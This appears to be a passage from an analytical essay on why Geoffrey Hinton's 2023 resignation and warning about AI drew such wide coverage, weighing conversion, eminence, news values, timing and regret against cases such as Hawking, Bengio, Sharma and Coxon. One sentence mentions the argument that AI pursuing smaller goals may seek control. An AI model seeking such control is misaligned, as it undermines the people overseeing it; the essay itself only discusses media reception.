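The total effect was also small. The paths in the main analysis add up to a difference in attitude of about 0.08 for the short conversion video and 0.13 for the long one, which is between a tenth and a fifth of the scale's standard deviation of 0.75.

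Several features of the experiment make it hard to say that conversion was the cause. More than half of the people who saw the plain video wrongly said that Lynas had changed his mind, which weakened the contrast between the groups. The conversion videos also rebutted four opposing claims, and speakers who raise and answer objections tend to be more persuasive. To separate the effect of conversion from that of rebuttal, Lyons and colleagues would have needed a video in which Lynas corrected myths that other people believed. Some of the questions about argument strength asked whether an argument had made the participant feel confident about the crops, which is close to asking about the opinion that argument strength was supposed to explain.

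Lyons and colleagues cite earlier work that suggests the opposite. In a 1973 experiment by Dutton, speakers who had abandoned a comfortable position for a new one seemed more trustworthy and changed more opinions than speakers who gave their organisation's line. Lyons and colleagues also warn that a change from favouring something to opposing it might have a different effect from the change they tested. Hinton's change was closer to this kind, although he still wanted companies to develop AI.

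If the Lynas result does carry over, Hinton's earlier rejection of the case for alarm made that case seem stronger to people, but his change of mind did not make them trust him more. This would help to explain how an article with so little argument could impress them, since Lynas's conversion had moved people nearly as much when it was unexplained as when it was explained. The Times gave only a few short paragraphs to the threat to humanity, but it did report that Hinton used to think such machines were "way off".

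A convert loses credibility if he attacks his old group too much, and he needs to keep something of his original identity, according to Columbia Business School's *Former Skeptics Can Be Your Best Spokespeople*. Hinton met both conditions, apparently without planning to. He praised Google on the day the story broke, and he went on speaking as a deep-learning scientist who thought the technology would do a lot of good.

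The March interview is a problem for this explanation too. Hinton had already told CBS that he had changed his mind about how soon general-purpose AI might arrive, and the reaction was apparently muted. So his change of mind alone did not make the resignation a major story. Coxon's case suggests that a change of mind isn't necessary either, since in his most widely shared sentence he reported what his colleagues believed and didn't mention his own past opinions.

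### Eminence

Researchers have long known that the source of a message affects how people respond to it. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students short articles and varied only the source. One article argued that an atomic submarine was practicable. Some students read that it came from Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper Pravda. At first the students discounted articles from untrustworthy sources. About a month later, they had come to separate the content from the source, and trusted sources had largely lost their advantage.

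Pornpitakpan's *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004) reviews five decades of research and finds that credible sources usually persuade more, though under some conditions less credible sources do. The speaker's influence also depends on the listener. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) had students hear two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable person. Those who expected a later discussion of the topic changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, whether or not the speaker was likable. Students without that reason to pay attention changed their opinions more when the speaker was likable, and the number of arguments made no difference.

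Although the result concerns likability rather than eminence, it suggests how busy readers may have taken in the news from Google. Someone glancing at a headline about a subject that did not yet affect her would rely on the label "the godfather of AI", while someone worried about her job might read on for the reasons. Lyons and colleagues drew on research that instead predicts that an unexpected message makes people examine the arguments more closely. Both may be true of different readers, but nobody surveyed readers in May 2023 to find out.

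Hinton himself may have made a stronger impression than what he said. The site Truth or Fiction recalled that a godfather of AI had resigned to discuss the risks of AI, but gave disinformation as the only example of those risks.

The cases give limited support to the idea that Hinton's eminence explains the coverage. Hawking was far more famous than Hinton, and his 2014 warning was reported worldwide, but attention to it faded quickly. The nineteen AAAI leaders were eminent in AI and received little attention. Bengio, Hopfield and Russell all signed the pause letter, but the headlines began with Musk. Editors evidently preferred a celebrity to an expert when they had to choose. Hinton was not a celebrity and seemed like one only because of his nickname, "the Godfather of AI".

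Coxon's post shows that a warning can spread without an eminent author, though not that one could have done so in 2023. Even Coxon did not have to rely entirely on his own standing, because Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed the post almost immediately.

### A date and a person

Johan Galtung and Mari Ruge proposed the best-known list of news values, the criteria by which editors judge whether an item is worth reporting. *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965) sets out twelve factors and examines how four Norwegian newspapers covered crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. One factor, frequency, concerns how long an event takes. A murder fits a daily newspaper because it happens between one edition and the next, while the building of a dam takes years and goes unreported until the dam opens.

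Language models had been improving for years, but Hinton's resignation gave newspapers an event with a date. It also satisfied many of the other factors. It was unexpected and negative, it concerned a member of an elite, and it let reporters tell a story about a technology through one person. The argument about smaller goals leading to a search for control has none of these qualities, and the resignation did not affect whether it was true.

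Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill updated the list in *What Is News? News Values Revisited (Again)* (2017). They studied leading stories in British newspapers and stories widely shared on social media, and arrived at fifteen values. Several of the new ones fit this case. One is exclusivity, since the Times had the story to itself. Others are conflict, surprise and drama, all present in the story of a man turning against his own invention. Follow-up, also on the list, would explain the second week of interviews. Hinton removed most of the conflict with Google in his tweet, but later stories mostly left the tweet out.

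Technology reporters' usual habits also helped the story spread. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, cites a review of 30 studies which found that coverage of AI was growing fast and was mostly positive and economic in outlook. Canadian research found that the country's newspapers treated AI more as business than as science and quoted few critics. Editors could run Hinton's departure as business news because a senior figure was leaving a large company. Hinton was also an industry source, the kind reporters relied on most, but he was saying the opposite of what such sources usually say. Nielsen rejects technologists' common complaint that the press is obsessed with killer robots, though he grants that such articles exist.

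Lists of news values explain too much if used carelessly, because researchers draw them up from what newspapers have printed, and a story that everyone has printed will always match several entries. A fair test needs stories that matched the lists but did not spread widely, such as Sharma's resignation. It had a date and a person, and it was unexpected and bad news, but it spread far less than Coxon's did seven months later. However, his letter was vague. An editor could not learn what had happened from "The world is in peril", and Galtung and Ruge say that editors prefer an event with a clear meaning.

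The best support for this explanation comes from comparing Hinton's interviews in March and May 2023. He gave nearly the same warning in both, but only in May was there a news event, his resignation, to report. The interviews also differed because he sounded less hesitant in May and because of the pause letter.

### Timing

ChatGPT had been public for five months when Hinton left. UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. In a Pew survey that March, 58 per cent of American adults had heard of it, although only 14 per cent had tried it. A warning about language models would have needed a long explanation a year earlier, but by May 2023 many readers had seen one write a poem, and many more knew somebody who had.

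Public familiarity with chatbots explains well why Hinton's warning reached further than those of Hawking and Musk in 2014, which concerned machines nobody had used. It can't explain why some warnings in the spring of 2023 reached further than others, because all of them came after the public had begun using ChatGPT. The AAAI leaders published their letter four months after ChatGPT came out and 26 days before the Times story. CBS broadcast its interview eleven days after the release of GPT-4.

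A story about a chatbot could also spread widely without readers having used one. Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient did so in June 2022, when the public could not try LaMDA. His story involved a person, a suspension and a strange idea, which again suggests that news values helped it spread. Timing probably affected whether people took such a story seriously. Editors could treat Lemoine as a curiosity, but by May 2023 they were asking Hinton what governments should do.

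Timing mattered again in 2026, when Sharma resigned before the summer's break-ins and Coxon resigned after them. These two cases are about the best available evidence for the effect of timing alone, but the comparison is imperfect because the two men also wrote very different messages.

### Regret without resignation

In the usual version of the story, Hinton resigned and regretted his work. The resignation and the regret need to be tested separately, because he denied the regret within hours and it appeared in only one of the eight early headlines compared earlier.

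Hinton's CBS interview included neither a resignation nor an expression of regret. Leike, Kokotajlo and Coxon resigned, but their main message was a complaint about how companies behaved. Bengio is the best example of someone who gave a warning and expressed something like regret without resigning.

Bengio changed his mind at about the same time as Hinton and for much the same reason. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or longer, and the performance of ChatGPT persuaded him that it might not. On 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement, the BBC reported that he felt "lost" over his life's work. He said he would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had realised how fast AI would develop. In August he wrote on his website that researchers like him found it hard to accept that their work might prove harmful. Throughout, he remained a professor at the University of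 Montreal and the head of its AI institute, Mila.

Bengio had won the same prize as Hinton, and the BBC's headline also called him an AI "godfather". The BBC quoted his doubts about his life's work more directly than the Times had quoted Hinton's. Nobody seems to have counted the articles about Bengio, but later writers date the series of departures and warnings from Hinton's resignation and give Bengio's interview no comparable place in it. If regret had been the main reason for the attention to Hinton, Bengio's interview ought to have spread at least as widely.

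Two things weaken the comparison with Bengio. He spoke a month later, when a "godfather of AI" expressing regret was no longer a surprise and the extinction statement was competing for coverage. He also had no company to leave. A professor who warns about AI companies risks friendships and perhaps some funding, but doesn't give up a salary from one of them. Bengio's case therefore involved neither a resignation nor the apparent sacrifice that came with it, so it can't be used to tell which of the two made more difference.

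Hinton's regret gave people a short way to retell the story, which may still have had an effect that a count of headlines would miss. Someone who had forgotten the rest of Metz's article could remember that the inventor was sorry, as did the reader who reminded Weiss-Blatt of Hinton in December. That would affect how long the story lasted more than how fast it spread.

### What the cases cannot separate

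The table compares the main cases against the five explanations. "Against interest" refers to how the warning looked to the public at the time. The last column is a rough judgement because comparable counts don't exist.

| Warning | Against interest | Change of mind | Eminent speaker | Dated personal event | Chatbots widely known | Reach of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking, 2014 | No | No | Yes | No, a remark in an interview | No | Wide but brief |
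| Gebru, 2020 | Yes | No | Within her field | Yes | No | Wide, but mostly about her job |
| Hinton on CBS, March 2023 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Apparently modest |
| AAAI leaders, April 2023 | No | No | Within their field | No | Yes | Apparently small |
| Hinton's resignation, May 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Wide |
| Bengio, May 2023 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Apparently less than Hinton's |
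| Sharma, February 2026 | Yes | Not clearly | No | Yes | Yes | Modest |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Yes | Not clearly | No | Yes | Yes | Very wide |

The two explanations that are hardest to separate are that the resignation drew attention as a sacrifice and that it drew attention as a news event. A resignation is both, so every case with a resignation supports the two explanations equally. Separating them would require an eminent person to give up a great deal without a specific event for newspapers to report, or to resign when everyone knew they were giving up nothing. Hinton's resignation came close to the second case, but most readers didn't know how little he was giving up.

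The effects of conversion and eminence are also hard to separate. The two prominent converts of 2023 were both founders of deep learning, and people cared about their change of mind because of who they were. Comparing Hinton with Russell helps somewhat, because Russell was also eminent and had been warning for years, yet he got less attention that spring than Hinton did in May. But Russell had neither changed his mind nor left a job, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences explains the gap in attention.

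Publication in The New York Times may also have widened the resignation's reach. Hinton gave the story exclusively to Metz, and nobody knows how much attention it would have received if he had announced it in a tweet. Leike's resignation, which he announced on X, is an imperfect comparison because he was less eminent and was talking about one company's priorities.

Hou and colleagues' study did not present the same warning with different descriptions of the speaker. An experiment that did could settle part of the question of why the resignation reached so many people. Researchers could ask participants which version they believe and which they would send to a friend. Such a test would be harder to run on editors, whose decisions came before readers'.

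Galtung and Ruge predicted that an event would be more likely to become news the more of their factors it had, and that an event weak in one factor would need strength in others. These predictions suit these cases better than a search for one cause. Hinton's resignation had all five of the advantages in the table. Coxon was not eminent, but he had a shocking sentence that a colleague confirmed, and his case followed a summer of break-ins. If the advantages make up for one another in this way, there is no definite answer to how much of Hinton's audience came from his fame and how much from his resignation.
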